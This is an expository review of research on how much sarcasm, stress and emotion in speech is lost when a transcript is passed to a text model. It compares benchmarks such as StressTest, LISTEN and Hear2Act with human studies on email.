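The audio removed 22% of the uncertainty about sarcasm, or 0.22 of one bit, so the text must have accounted for 0.02 bits. For emotion, the audio removed 20% of the uncertainty and carried more than ten times as much information as the text. For questions, the audio carried 2.4 times as much information as the text, a difference of 0.38 bits, so the text carried about 0.27 bits.

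The text of a single line of sitcom dialogue is thus almost useless to GPT-2 for detecting sarcasm. A classifier that was equally confident about every clip, and as accurate as it was confident, would be right about 58% of the time with the 0.02 bits from text and about 77% of the time with the 0.22 bits from audio. The audio still leaves 0.78 of the original bit of uncertainty, which isn't surprising because sarcasm has no single tone of voice.

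A transcript loses about 58% of what the audio conveys about questions and about 91% of what it conveys about sarcasm. Measured in bits, however, it loses nearly twice as much about questions as about sarcasm. Yadavalli and colleagues conclude that prosody adds comparatively little about questions, which is true as a proportion but not in bits. The transcript keeps a fair share of the information about questions because word order identifies some of them, such as "are you coming", but word order can't identify "you're leaving already" as a question.

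The test may also underestimate how much the voice adds for questions. It excluded anything shorter than two seconds, which probably removed most echo questions like "Cancel it?", where pitch matters most. It also counted a sentence as a question if its transcript ended in a question mark. If the transcriber chose that mark from the wording alone, the text would predict the label well even when the speaker's voice suggested something else.

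### How far the estimates apply to real conversations

The biggest limitation is that the models were given only single sentences. Yadavalli and colleagues note that the previous utterance helps to identify sarcasm, as earlier work with the same sitcom clips had found. If a user has just complained about having five meetings on Friday, a text model has good evidence that "Great, put another meeting in my Friday" is sarcastic. With context, the transcript would provide more than 0.02 bits of information, and the share found only in the voice would probably fall. The researchers expect prosody to add mostly local information, so longer recordings might help the audio models much less. Their figures are most relevant to cases like an automated phone line answering a new caller, where there is little earlier conversation.

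The text models were also weak by current standards. Larger versions of GPT-2 did little better than smaller ones, but even the largest is far smaller than the language models of 2026. Some sarcasm is obvious from the words to anyone who knows about the world, as in the researchers' example "Wow, the dog smells amazing after rolling around in the garbage!", so a current model would probably extract more from the text. A better audio model might also extract more from the recordings, so the gap could widen or narrow. No text model could tell whether "I really love this place!" was sarcastic without context.

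The calculation also treats everything in the audio except the words as prosody. Yadavalli and colleagues argue that the non-prosodic part, such as background noise and accent, is mostly irrelevant, though they acknowledge that laughter and filler words might matter. This assumption is riskier with sitcoms, because a clip may include studio laughter, and if the same characters appear in both training and test clips, a model could learn which of them is usually sarcastic. Either would make prosody look more informative than it is.

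Yadavalli and colleagues chose the best of many training runs by their scores on the test data, which favours lucky runs. With only 690 sarcasm clips, luck could account for part of a figure as small as 0.02 bits. However, the audio models were probably not missing much that was in the words, because for sarcasm and emotion, models trained on both audio and transcripts did no better than the best models trained on audio alone.

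All the speech was English, and the results may not hold in languages such as Mandarin, where pitch also distinguishes one word from another. Sarcasm is also much rarer in ordinary conversation than in a collection where half the remarks are sarcastic. If one remark in twenty is sarcastic, the uncertainty about whether a given remark is sarcastic is 0.29 bits, so the voice can't supply more than that on average. If audio still removed 22% of that uncertainty, it would supply about 0.06 bits. Yadavalli and colleagues expect the ratio between audio and text to be more stable than the number of bits.

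Tone can matter even if it adds little information on average, because bits don't measure the consequences of a misunderstanding. A transcript is enough for many requests, but the few exceptions may include a reluctant "yes" to sending £2,000.

### When the words predict the tone

Much of prosody is predictable from the text. A reader can usually guess that the main stress in "Legumes are a good source of vitamins" falls on *vitamins*. In *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) measured how well text predicts prosody in 585 hours of English audiobooks read by 2,456 narrators. They trained language models to predict how each word sounded from the word alone, from the word and those before it, or from the word and those on both sides.

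The original estimates of the overlap between text and prosody are in nats. The figures below are approximate conversions to bits, at about 1.44 bits per nat. "Prominence" is a score for how much a word stands out, combining pitch, loudness and duration. "Relative prominence" compares a word's prominence with that of the three previous words.

| Feature of the word | Word alone | With earlier words | With words on both sides |
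|---|---|---|---|
| Prominence | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Relative prominence | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Loudness | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Duration per syllable | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| Pause afterwards | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The overlap for pitch was far larger, but Wolf and colleagues described each word's pitch curve with eight numbers instead of one, so the pitch result isn't comparable with the rest.

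The word alone is a good guide to its duration and overall prominence, partly because little words like "of" are usually short and weak. Context more than doubles the overlap for relative prominence, which is closer to sentence stress. This fits the idea that speakers often stress a word because of what came before.

These figures can't show what percentage of prosody is redundant, because loudness and duration are continuous quantities, whose entropy can be negative. Wolf and colleagues' estimate for duration is below zero before the models are given any text, so there is no sensible total to take a percentage of.

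Overlap also differs from the unique information that Yadavalli and colleagues measured. Overlap is how well a reader can predict the way a word sounded, while unique information is how much hearing the word would help the reader understand the speaker. Both can be high. Suppose a speaker puts the stress where a reader would expect it in 95 sentences out of 100, and moves it in the other five to contradict somebody. The stress is highly predictable, but a transcript loses the change in meaning in those five sentences.

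Prosody can also be unpredictable without being meaningful, because people vary their pitch and pace out of habit or to breathe. Wolf and colleagues found that text doesn't fully predict prosody and suggest that prosody therefore carries information beyond the words. That is probably true, but their experiment can't show how much of the unpredicted part is meaningful, and better models might have predicted some of it.

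Regev, Ohams and colleagues (2025), in *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context*, asked how many surrounding words help predict prosody. They removed punctuation, which Wolf and colleagues had left in, because a comma is a strong hint that the narrator paused. Averaged over all the features, predictions stopped improving after five to eight earlier words and after only one or two later ones. There were exceptions. For example, earlier words did not improve predictions of duration beyond what the word itself allowed.

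Regev and colleagues suggest that prosody may repeat information from several words back that a listener has begun to forget. For instance, stress on *Ana* might remind a listener that Ben was mentioned earlier in the sentence. If they are right, this kind of prosody is less useful to a text model than to a person, because the model has the earlier words in its input.

Audiobooks probably exaggerate the overlap. Regev and colleagues point out that authors write books knowing the text must work without a voice. Narrators then decide how to read a sentence largely from the text. But someone phoning their bank knows what they want before they choose any words, and may express part of it through tone instead of words.

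### Sarcasm by email and by voice

People have similar trouble with sarcasm when they can't hear it. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments on how well people convey tone in emails and how well they think they do. In one, which Mark Vickers described for the American Management Association, 30 pairs of students were given statements to communicate, half sarcastic and half serious, some by email and others by voice recording. Recipients correctly identified whether a statement was sarcastic 73% of the time by voice and 56% by email, which was no better than chance.

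If recipients mistook sarcastic statements for serious ones as often as the reverse, the 73% accuracy corresponds to about 0.16 bits and the 56% to about 0.01. The figures for the sitcom clips were 0.22 and 0.02. Such a close match must be partly luck, because the statements, speakers and methods were all different, but it is some evidence that the low figure for text wasn't just due to GPT-2's limitations.

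The senders expected their emails to be clearer than they were. Kruger and colleagues attribute this to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. The writer of a sarcastic email "hears" the sarcasm while typing and forgets that the reader won't. To test this, the researchers had some people read their emails aloud in the opposite tone to the one they intended. Their overconfidence disappeared, presumably because hearing the other tone made the ambiguity obvious.

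*Overconfidence at the Keyboard* (Riordan and Trichtinger, 2016) reports three experiments in which email writers and readers were both more confident about conveying or recognising emotion than their accuracy justified. This supports the earlier finding about overconfidence, but the experiments did not repeat the comparison between email and voice. Knowing the other person may not help much. Savitsky (2011) argues that people can let their guard down with friends because they overestimate how similarly they and their friends see things.

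People also overestimate how well they are understood when they speak aloud. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (Petrasch and Jucks, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people recorded an ambiguous phrase with one of four meanings in mind. The speakers overestimated how often listeners would identify the intended meaning, even when the listeners didn't know the language.

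Someone speaking sarcastically to a cascade may therefore be in a worse position than someone writing an email. The email writer knows that the recipient will see only text, but the speaker has heard their own sarcastic tone and may not realize that the language model will receive only a transcript.

Petrasch and Jucks tested whether people expect a voice chatbot to detect sarcasm that they themselves recognise only from the situation. They showed 327 students in German-speaking countries videos of conversations with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, the chatbot says the cafeteria is open for another half hour, but a student goes there and finds it shut. She replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." In another version, the cafeteria is open and the reply is sincere. She says this in a neutral tone in both versions.

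When the events implied sarcasm, participants said the chatbot would take the remark as sarcastic in 35.8% of cases, compared with 1.4% when the events didn't. They less often expected it to reply accordingly. When choosing between two replies, they expected the one that fitted the sarcasm in only 17.7% of cases, compared with 3.75% for the sincere version. The participants were watching someone else, and the study had no comparison with a human listener, so it can't show whether people overestimate chatbots more than they overestimate each other.

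Pollmann and Roos (2025) report more encouraging evidence about writing in *I get u*, a study of messages that people had really sent. They collected 171 text messages answering a friend's invitation or request, and 61 emails from work or education. On a nine-point scale, the sender rated how positive the message was meant to be, and the receiver rated how positive it had seemed.

The average ratings were very close, at 7.39 and 7.25 for texts and 6.92 and 7.07 for emails. Pollmann and Roos conclude that people correctly interpret the tone of everyday messages. Their results count against the popular belief that written messages usually seem colder than the sender intended. The averages are less convincing evidence about individual messages, because misreadings in opposite directions cancel out. The correlation between senders' and receivers' ratings was only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for emails.

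For texts, these figures imply that the gap between the two ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. A receiver who ignored the message and always answered "7.4" would have been off by only about 1.4. This comparison is a little unfair, since people use rating scales differently and most of the messages were friendly, which leaves little variation to detect. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that receivers judged each message accurately. The study also measured how positive a message was, which is easier to judge than whether "lovely" was a joke.

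### Punctuation and emoji as substitutes for tone

Writers can show stress with italics or capitals, and use a comma to show where to divide a sentence. Emoticons such as ;-) seem to convey attitude better than punctuation does. Filik, Țurcan and colleagues (2015), in *Sarcasm and emoticons*, asked people to rate sarcastic and literal messages and found that emoticons influenced whether readers understood the sarcasm, and how it made them feel, more than punctuation marks did. The Association for Psychological Science's *You’re Joking* reports a later study by two of the same researchers, who suggest that an emoticon may communicate sarcasm faster than extra words would.

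Holtgraves and Robinson (2020) found in *Emoji can facilitate recognition of conveyed indirect meaning* that emoji can also help readers recognize indirect meaning more generally. But earlier research they discuss found that readers treat a message as ambiguous when the emoticon conflicts with the words, which is a problem for sarcasm because it often depends on such a conflict. In the everyday messages Pollmann and Roos studied, emoji made no detectable difference to the gap between intended and perceived tone. This doesn't show that emoji are useless, because senders may have added them to the messages that most needed them.

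Some written substitutes for tone of voice reflect badly on the writer. In two experiments on work emails, *Do You Get What I Mean?!?* found that readers took repeated punctuation marks as a sign of something bad about the writer's character. Yet people in a pilot survey thought repeated question marks were meant to convey something about the situation. Listeners may attribute an impatient tone to a bad morning, but "Where is the report???" can make its author look like an impatient person.

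Written substitutes also convey only what the writer decides to express. An emoji can show that a remark is a joke, but people don't usually type the pause before a reluctant "yes" and may not know they paused. None of these studies measured in bits how much of the loss emoji and punctuation recover, so we can't subtract their contribution from Yadavalli and colleagues' figures.

People who write a message can reread it, see that it sounds angry and add a smiley. Callers convey tone with their voice and rarely put it into words as well, so speech recognition produces a text that nobody wrote with a reader in mind. If a caller says "Great, put another meeting in my Friday" sarcastically, the transcript will usually contain nothing to mark the sarcasm.

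## What text-trained models make of a request without its tone

A text model may take "Great, put another meeting in my Friday" as an instruction because its input doesn't show the sarcastic tone, or because it doesn't know what that tone implies. Marking the tone in the input would help only in the first case. People can have either problem too. Someone reading a transcript of a friend's phone call can't hear the tone, while a beginner in English may hear the stress in "I didn't say *she* stole the money" without realising that it suggests somebody else may have stolen it.

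One way to tell the problems apart is to describe the speaker's tone in the transcript. If the model's answers improve a lot, it was mainly missing that information.

### StressTest with the stress written in

Yosha and colleagues made this comparison with StressTest, which has 218 recordings of 101 sentences, all read by the same actor. Eighty-five of the sentences have two versions and 16 have three. In 170 of the recordings, the actor stresses a single word.

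For each recording, a system has to choose between two written meanings. An example in the study's grading instructions is "I asked you to call her yesterday", with stress on *call*. This implies that the speaker wanted a call and not, say, a text message. Suppose the other option is that the speaker cares about the day. The systems get different evidence for making the choice:

- A speech-native model gets the recording.
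- A text model gets the correct transcript and a note that the speaker stressed *call*.
- In a cascade with a stress detector, a program called WhiStress processes the recording, then passes a text model its own transcript and its own guess at the stressed words.

Models don't always answer with a plain "1" or "2", so GPT-4o reads each reply and records which option it chose.

Yosha and colleagues don't report scores for a text model given only the plain transcript, but any system that gets only the words would score about 50%. A score well above that therefore shows that the system got information from the stress.

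| Text model | Correct stress marks | Marks from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 61.4% | 50.9% |

Using text with the stress marked, GPT-4o came fairly close to the 92.6% that individual human listeners scored from the recordings. Its score was only 2.8 points lower when the marks came from the detector, a difference of about six recordings that could easily be chance. A cascade can therefore preserve stress if one of its components detects it and marks it in the text. The smaller models did much worse with the same marks, so some of them evidently lacked the knowledge to interpret the cue as well as the cue itself.

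The speech-native models took the test three times: with the recording alone, with the recording and a list of the stressed words, and with the correct transcript as well.

| Speech-native model | Recording only | Plus stressed words | Plus transcript too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| gpt-4o-audio | 68.8% | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 64.6% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
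| Audio Flamingo 3 | 56.8% | 64.6% | 66.0% |
| SALMONN | 55.9% | 66.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 53.2% | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 52.2% | 51.3% | 55.5% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.1% |

With only the recording, the four lowest-scoring models did no better than guessing, allowing for chance variation over 218 items. A model that Yosha and colleagues trained specifically on stress reached 86.2%. Adding a list of the stressed words eliminated almost nine-tenths of Gemini's errors and about half of gpt-4o-audio's. Both models already had the recording, so they could in principle have heard everything on the list.

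Gemini's main difficulty was picking out the stress. When asked to name the stressed words, it found 75% of them, but it also named so many others that only 36% of its answers were correct. WhiStress scored 88% on both measures. Phi-4 had a different difficulty, since it did no better than guessing even when given the list of stressed words.

The best general-purpose models of 2025 thus largely knew what emphasis implied once somebody told them where it fell.

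### How much the two-choice test proves

GPT-4o's score of 86.2% overstates how many items it could answer, because a guess is right half the time. If it guessed at random on every item it couldn't answer, it could answer about 72% of them. On the same assumption, the human listeners could answer about 85%, and gpt-4o-audio, working from the recording, about 38%.

Models, like the human listeners, also get some help from the two options they are given. A model can sometimes succeed just by picking the option that mentions the stressed word. Such matching can't be very effective, or the small models would have done better, but it may have inflated the scores.

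Yosha and colleagues also ran a version without options, in which models explained the speaker's intention in their own words and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning partly right or vague. Working from the recordings, Gemini averaged 3.82 and gpt-4o-audio 3.09, while the other general-purpose models scored between 1.89 and 2.84. No text model was given stress-marked transcripts in this version, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o could have explained the right meaning without options to choose from. The scores also depend more on the grader than in the two-choice test, where it only has to identify the model's choice.

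The use of a single actor is a smaller concern, because the order is the same on the 202 recordings in StressPresso, Yosha and colleagues' four-speaker set: 89.6% for people, 83.6% for GPT-4o with correct marks, 79.7% with the detector's marks, 72.7% for Gemini and 64.8% for gpt-4o-audio. StressPresso has a different weakness, since its annotators inferred the speakers' intended meaning from existing recordings.

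### Describing the voice to a newer model

The StressTest scores cover only stress and include no models later than 2025. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested newer systems on a wider range of cues. In each scenario, the caller's words stay the same and only the sound of the call changes, which changes the action a voice agent should take. In one, a person in debt says, "I can do forty dollars today. That's everything I have until Friday." The agent should normally process the payment, but if the caller is sobbing, it should start a hardship review instead.

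A cascade of Whisper and the text model gpt-oss-120b carried out the routine request on 58% of the calls where the sound meant the caller needed protection. This is expected when the cue is missing, since taking forty dollars is a sensible response to the words alone.

Mangla then gave a text-only model a written description of the caller's delivery. On emotional calls where the scenario didn't spell out the rule to follow, the model scored 0.76 out of 1. No speech-native system scored above 0.57 on those calls from the audio alone. Mangla chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the description came from the specification for the recording, so it was probably more reliable than a real emotion detector's output. Even so, the result suggests that a recent text model can often work out how to respond to a sobbing caller if told that the caller is sobbing.

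Novelists write "she sobbed" and "he said sarcastically", and usually go on to describe what happened next. A text model can learn from this how people respond to sobbing without ever processing the sound. The experiments show that models understand *words for* tone. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, accordingly use a transcript with a written cue as the benchmark for how well an audio model might do if it made full use of the audio it receives.

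### When the conversation supplies the stress

Often the text doesn't describe the voice, but a model can still sometimes infer from context which word was stressed. Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing What to Stress* with CAST, a benchmark they built mainly to test speech synthesisers. It contains 113 sentences, each with two possible contexts. One sentence is "She published the essay in the winter issue." The stress belongs on *winter* if the previous remark was "The editor wrote it ran in the spring", and on *published* if it was "I believed she sent a draft".

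| Text model | Correct word | Correct in both contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.2% | 5.3% |

The right-hand column is more informative, because a model that always picked the same word in a sentence would never get both contexts right. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, got both right for about three-quarters of the sentences. Three people each tried 50 items and agreed with the benchmark's answers 80% to 94% of the time, so Claude was within the human range on single items.

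However, the items favour language models. GPT-5 mini wrote them, and Turetzky and colleagues discarded any on which two other models disagreed about the stressed word. The contexts are also unusually helpful, because each contains the mistake that the sentence corrects, so a model can find the stressed word by comparing the two. In the email example, a context such as "Didn't you want me to send Ana the draft?" would do little to show which word the user stressed in "Don't email Ana the draft".

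In ordinary prose, context seems to help much less. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, trained models to predict how strongly audiobook narrators had emphasised each word. Adding up to three preceding sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Perhaps narrators rarely stress a word to correct something in the previous few sentences. The study also covered emphasis of every kind, most of which has nothing to do with contrast. The two results suggest that context can replace stress when somebody has just said something that needs correcting, but is a poor substitute otherwise.

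### Default readings

When context doesn't help, a model can rely on how people usually say a sentence. In a test on audiobooks, software sorted the words into three levels of emphasis based on pitch, loudness and duration. Giving each word its most common level, regardless of the sentence, was right 62.0% of the time. The best text model reached 68.8%, and the best model that received the recordings reached 84.7%. Part of the latter model's advantage was built in, because the software derived the levels from the same recordings.

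Larger text models barely improved on smaller ones and tended to make the same mistakes. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a likely reason in passages that two people had read aloud. The two readers gave the same level of stress to only 64% of the words, while the best text model matched one reader on 67% and the other on 71%. The model was apparently predicting what the two readings had in common. This works well for guessing how an unknown person will say something, but it fails when a particular person says it in an unusual way, which is when stress is most informative.

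Chat models did worse when the researchers simply asked them for the levels. GPT-4o scored 59.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 60.5%, both below the 62.0% achievable without looking at the sentence. They put the last word in the top level 81% and 77% of the time, compared with 32% for the narrators. The researchers had told the models that emphasis tends to fall late in a phrase, but commercial models chose the last word too often even without this hint.

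Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Qwen3.8 27B, and it predicted emphasis with 66.7% accuracy. The model's own answers were 62.0% accurate, even with 500 worked examples in the prompt. A model's answers about which word a speaker would stress may therefore reflect only part of what it has learned from text.

If models apply the same default when they interpret requests, they will tend to read "Don't email Ana the draft" as a remark about the draft. This is a guess, because the experiment tested whether models could label emphasis, not how they used it.

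### Working out feelings from the words

Some speakers choose words that show their attitude even without tone of voice. "No, no, I'll do it myself. Again." reads as resentful because of the last word. The example comes from *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for inferring what people feel from indirect remarks. It has 300 written scenarios, divided equally among sarcasm, mixed signals, strategic politeness, passive aggression and deflection, which means changing the subject to avoid an awkward topic. Each scenario includes a few sentences of background, who is speaking to whom, and a quoted remark. The model has to choose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight.

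The seven models tested scored from 13.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 25.0% (Llama-3.1-70B), where guessing would give 12.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19.3% and GPT-5 mini 18.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them three examples, made no difference on average. Chun and colleagues compare these scores with "54% human majority agreement" and conclude that language models have a major gap in pragmatic reasoning, or working out what people mean beyond what they literally say.

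The gap is probably much smaller than that. The 54% is the share of scenarios in which exactly two of the three annotators chose the same emotion, not how often a person was right. Annotators matched the reference answer 61% of the time on average, but that answer came largely from their own votes. According to the published counts, two annotators of the same scenario agreed only 32% of the time. A new person taking the test would probably score between 32% and 61%.

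Formatting problems also lowered some models' scores a lot. Chun and colleagues marked answers wrong if their software couldn't read them, including 37% of Gemini's and 28% of GPT-5 mini's. Among readable answers, Gemini was right about 21% of the time and GPT-5 mini about 26%.

The results for sarcasm are the most relevant to tone. The models averaged 15.2% on it, their lowest score among the five kinds of remark, although annotators agreed on it most. Chun and colleagues suggest that people rely on cues such as "tonal incongruity" that models can't get from text. But the annotators were also reading text, so the lack of a voice can't by itself explain why they did better.

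A model can also recognise the sarcasm and still give a wrong answer. In one scenario, a programmer accidentally wipes out most of a day's work, and a teammate sighs and says, "Well, that went... great." All three annotators chose sadness, so a model that recognised the sarcasm but answered anger would be marked wrong. In ten cases a model answered "sarcasm", which wasn't on the list, and the researchers converted this to disgust. CEI shows that models are bad at predicting which emotion a small group of students would choose, but it is weaker evidence about whether an assistant would book the unwanted meeting.

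### Whether models ask

A model that can't tell what a user meant could ask for clarification. Few researchers seem to have tested whether text models do this when the missing information is tone. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can often recognise that a written question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but nearly always just answer when asked the question itself. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but did so for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions without context. Ambiguity is probably harder to spot when it comes only from missing stress, since the written request usually has one natural reading.

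Developers of voice agents expect them to ask about words they may have misheard. Under the grading instructions in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, an agent working from a transcript should allow for transcription errors and clarify what the user wants, especially before doing something irreversible. For agents that process audio directly, the instructions mention letters, numbers, names and codes. An agent that checked only for mishearing would not ask about a reluctant "yes" that it had heard correctly.

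*Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It uses 480 scenarios in which a simulated customer wants something, such as a cheap flight, but doesn't at first mention three other needs. The assistant can ask questions, recommend one of 11 options or close the deal. If it recommends an overnight flight to a customer who prefers to travel by day, the customer may say only "That could work", in a hesitant voice. Five text models received either the transcript alone or the transcript with a label showing whether the customer's needs were still unmet.

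| Average over five text models | Transcript only | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ended on the best option | 26.9% | 63.7% |
| Settled too early on a worse one | 69.7% | 26.7% |
| Questions asked per dialogue | 1.8 | 4.3 |

The models could ask useful questions, but they usually stopped too soon without a sign that the customer was reluctant. When the customer stated the objection, the models found the best option 66.4% of the time from the transcript alone. A label indicating only that something was wrong was therefore almost as useful as a stated objection. Claude Opus 4.6 found the best option 50.3% of the time without the label, much better than the average, and 79.8% of the time with it. A strong model can apparently make up for some of the missing tone, but not most of it.

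The label gives the model more information than a voice would, because it states the conclusion a listener should draw, that the customer is not yet satisfied. StressTest identifies the stressed word and leaves the model to work out the meaning. Liu and colleagues therefore show that text models act sensibly once they are told a customer has doubts, but they don't show that the models would infer those doubts from a description such as "long pause, rising pitch".

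In a smaller test with 48 of the scenarios, every reply was labelled as unsatisfied, whether it was or not. The success rate was 34.8% with no labels, 53.3% with these labels and 68.1% with correct ones. An assistant that can't hear hesitation may therefore do better to assume some doubt than to take every "yes" at face value. But unlike real customers, the simulated ones never lost patience.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much trouble a mistake would cause. Suppose one "yes" in 50 to a bank transfer is reluctant, and a wrong transfer is 100 times as much trouble for the user as answering a question. If the model checks every time, users answer 50 questions for each wrong transfer prevented, which is half as much trouble as the transfer would have caused.

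## When the words and the voice disagree: tests on emotion and sarcasm

Text models handle a doubtful customer much better when a label marks the doubt. A speech-native model receives the hesitant voice, so it might not need the label, but it is difficult to test whether the model uses the voice. If someone shouts "I'm furious with you" and a model answers "anger", it may have responded to the shouting or only to the word *furious*. Many standard collections of emotional speech contain sentences like this, and a model can score well on them from the words alone.

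A conflict test avoids the problem. The speaker says something like "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!" in a sad voice, and the model has to name the emotion in the voice. If it answers "happy", it followed the words. A model that generally does this shows what researchers call lexical dominance. Without such a test, even systems built to recognise emotion can look better than they are. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) compared eight approaches, most of which did well on three ordinary datasets but lost accuracy when tone and words conflicted.

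### Emotion with neutral, conflicting or no words

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, introduced a benchmark called LISTEN. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about the speaker's emotion, with recordings that last 3.5 seconds on average. There are four conditions:

- **Neutral words** (3,428 questions): actors say bland sentences such as "Kids are talking by the door" with different emotions.
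- **Matching words** (3,155): the words and the voice convey the same emotion.
- **Conflicting words** (381): the clips are sarcastic lines from television, where the words suggest one emotion and the voice another.
- **No words** (975): the speaker laughs, sighs or breathes audibly.

In the first three conditions, the researchers gave models the transcript, the recording or both. The table shows accuracy in the conditions where models can't infer the answer from the words.

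| System | Neutral words, audio | Neutral words, audio and transcript | Conflicting words, audio | Conflicting words, audio and transcript | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 41.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 38.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3% | 25.3% | 37.4% | 39.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0% | 19.8% | 38.5% | 39.1% | 22.7% |
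| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 16.9% | 16.9% | 39.0% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

Adding the transcript of a neutral sentence lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score by 14 points, even though the transcript contains no information about the speaker's emotion. The model labeled 48% of the angry clips neutral from the recording alone, and 76% with the transcript added. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share fell from 43% to 29%. Perhaps the transcript helped Gemini attribute the emotion to the voice by showing that the words were bland.

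When the words and the voice conflicted, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did noticeably better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Its lead was 3.6 points, or at most 14 questions, which could be due to chance. On wordless sounds, every model did worse than that program.

The commonest answer is a demanding baseline, though, because nobody told the models which answer was commonest. Chen, Guo and colleagues also calculated how often each model would be right if it kept its own habits but ignored the clip:

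expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion *i*, and qᵢ is the share of clips for which *i* is correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives 23.3% on conflicting clips with a transcript and 9.3% on wordless ones. Its actual scores of 42.6% and 15.7% were well above these, so it got some information from the clips. With audio, the models also began to overuse "ridicule" and "frustration" on the sarcastic lines, so they evidently detected that something was amiss but identified it poorly.

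The wordless scores may be too low for another reason. In one published example, a model answered "happiness" and lost the point because the correct answer was "excitement". The question was about the emotional tone "conveyed by the literal meaning of this statement", although the clip contained no statement.

### Happy words in a sad voice

LISTEN's conflicting clips are sarcastic, which makes them difficult for reasons besides the conflict. Corrêa, Lima and colleagues used simpler clips in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025). They had GPT-4.5 write 104 sentences. Some name an emotion, some only imply one ("I can't stop smiling after our date last night") and some are neutral. Three speech synthesisers each read every sentence in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, which made 1,248 clips. The researchers told four speech-native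 models to judge the emotion by tone of voice and ignore the meaning of the words.

The models mostly ignored the instruction. When the sentence named an emotion, their answers matched the words 80% to 100% of the time and the voice only 25% to 29%. The words and the voice agree in a quarter of these clips, so a model that always follows the words will match the voice 25% of the time. Audio Flamingo 3 did this on the clips from one synthesiser, matching the words 100% of the time and the voice 25%. Corrêa and colleagues compare the voice scores to random guessing, since there were four options, but the high match with the words shows that the models were not guessing.

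The models followed the words less when the words revealed less about the emotion. When the emotion was only implied, SALMONN's answers matched the words at most about a third of the time, and the same was true for the voice. On neutral sentences, Audio Flamingo 3 correctly identified the emotion in the voice in up to 41% of clips. A small classifier trained to recognise emotion from sound got 46% to 53% right across all the sentences, so the clips did contain a usable cue.

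A model might detect the emotion in a voice but not report it if it gives only one overall verdict. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking for two answers, the emotion in the voice and whether the words were positive, neutral or negative. The test used 5,879 synthetic clips, including some in which a sad voice says things like "I am fine".

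| Voice and words | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | GPT-audio-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, positive | 2% | 27% | 44% | 0% |
| Happy, negative | 0% | 1% | 13% | 0% |
| Sad, positive | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Disgusted, positive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures measure how often a model got both answers right. Two of the models sometimes recognised an angry "I appreciate that", but a sad "I am fine" was almost never recognised. The sad case may matter more for a voice assistant, since angry callers usually find other ways to make themselves clear.

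### How well people do

People don't score 100% on such clips either. LISTEN has no human scores, but Corrêa and colleagues asked 40 people to identify emotions in a sample of their clips and in real recordings. The listeners identified the emotion correctly in 70.8% of the real recordings and in 62.0%, 58.1% and 39.4% of the clips from the three synthesisers. The third synthesiser evidently conveyed emotion poorly, but that doesn't explain the models' failure, because the models did about as badly on the clips that people found easiest.

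The real recordings came from a collection of acted speech that also supplies some of LISTEN's neutral sentences. The people had four options and LISTEN's models had eight, so their scores aren't directly comparable. After correcting for lucky guesses, the people's 70.8% corresponds to recognising about 61% of the clips, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 34.9% to about 26%, or 33% with the transcript. This comparison is rough because LISTEN includes other actors and emotions, but the gap is probably real.

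Chen, Ho and colleagues also had three people listen to 150 of their clips. The listeners' majority vote matched the intended emotion 64.6% of the time. They often heard weakly expressed emotions as neutral, and people had made similar mistakes with the original actors' recordings. A model that calls a mildly sad voice neutral is therefore making much the same mistake as people do, but it is harder to excuse calling three-quarters of angry voices neutral.

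### Finding answers in muffled speech

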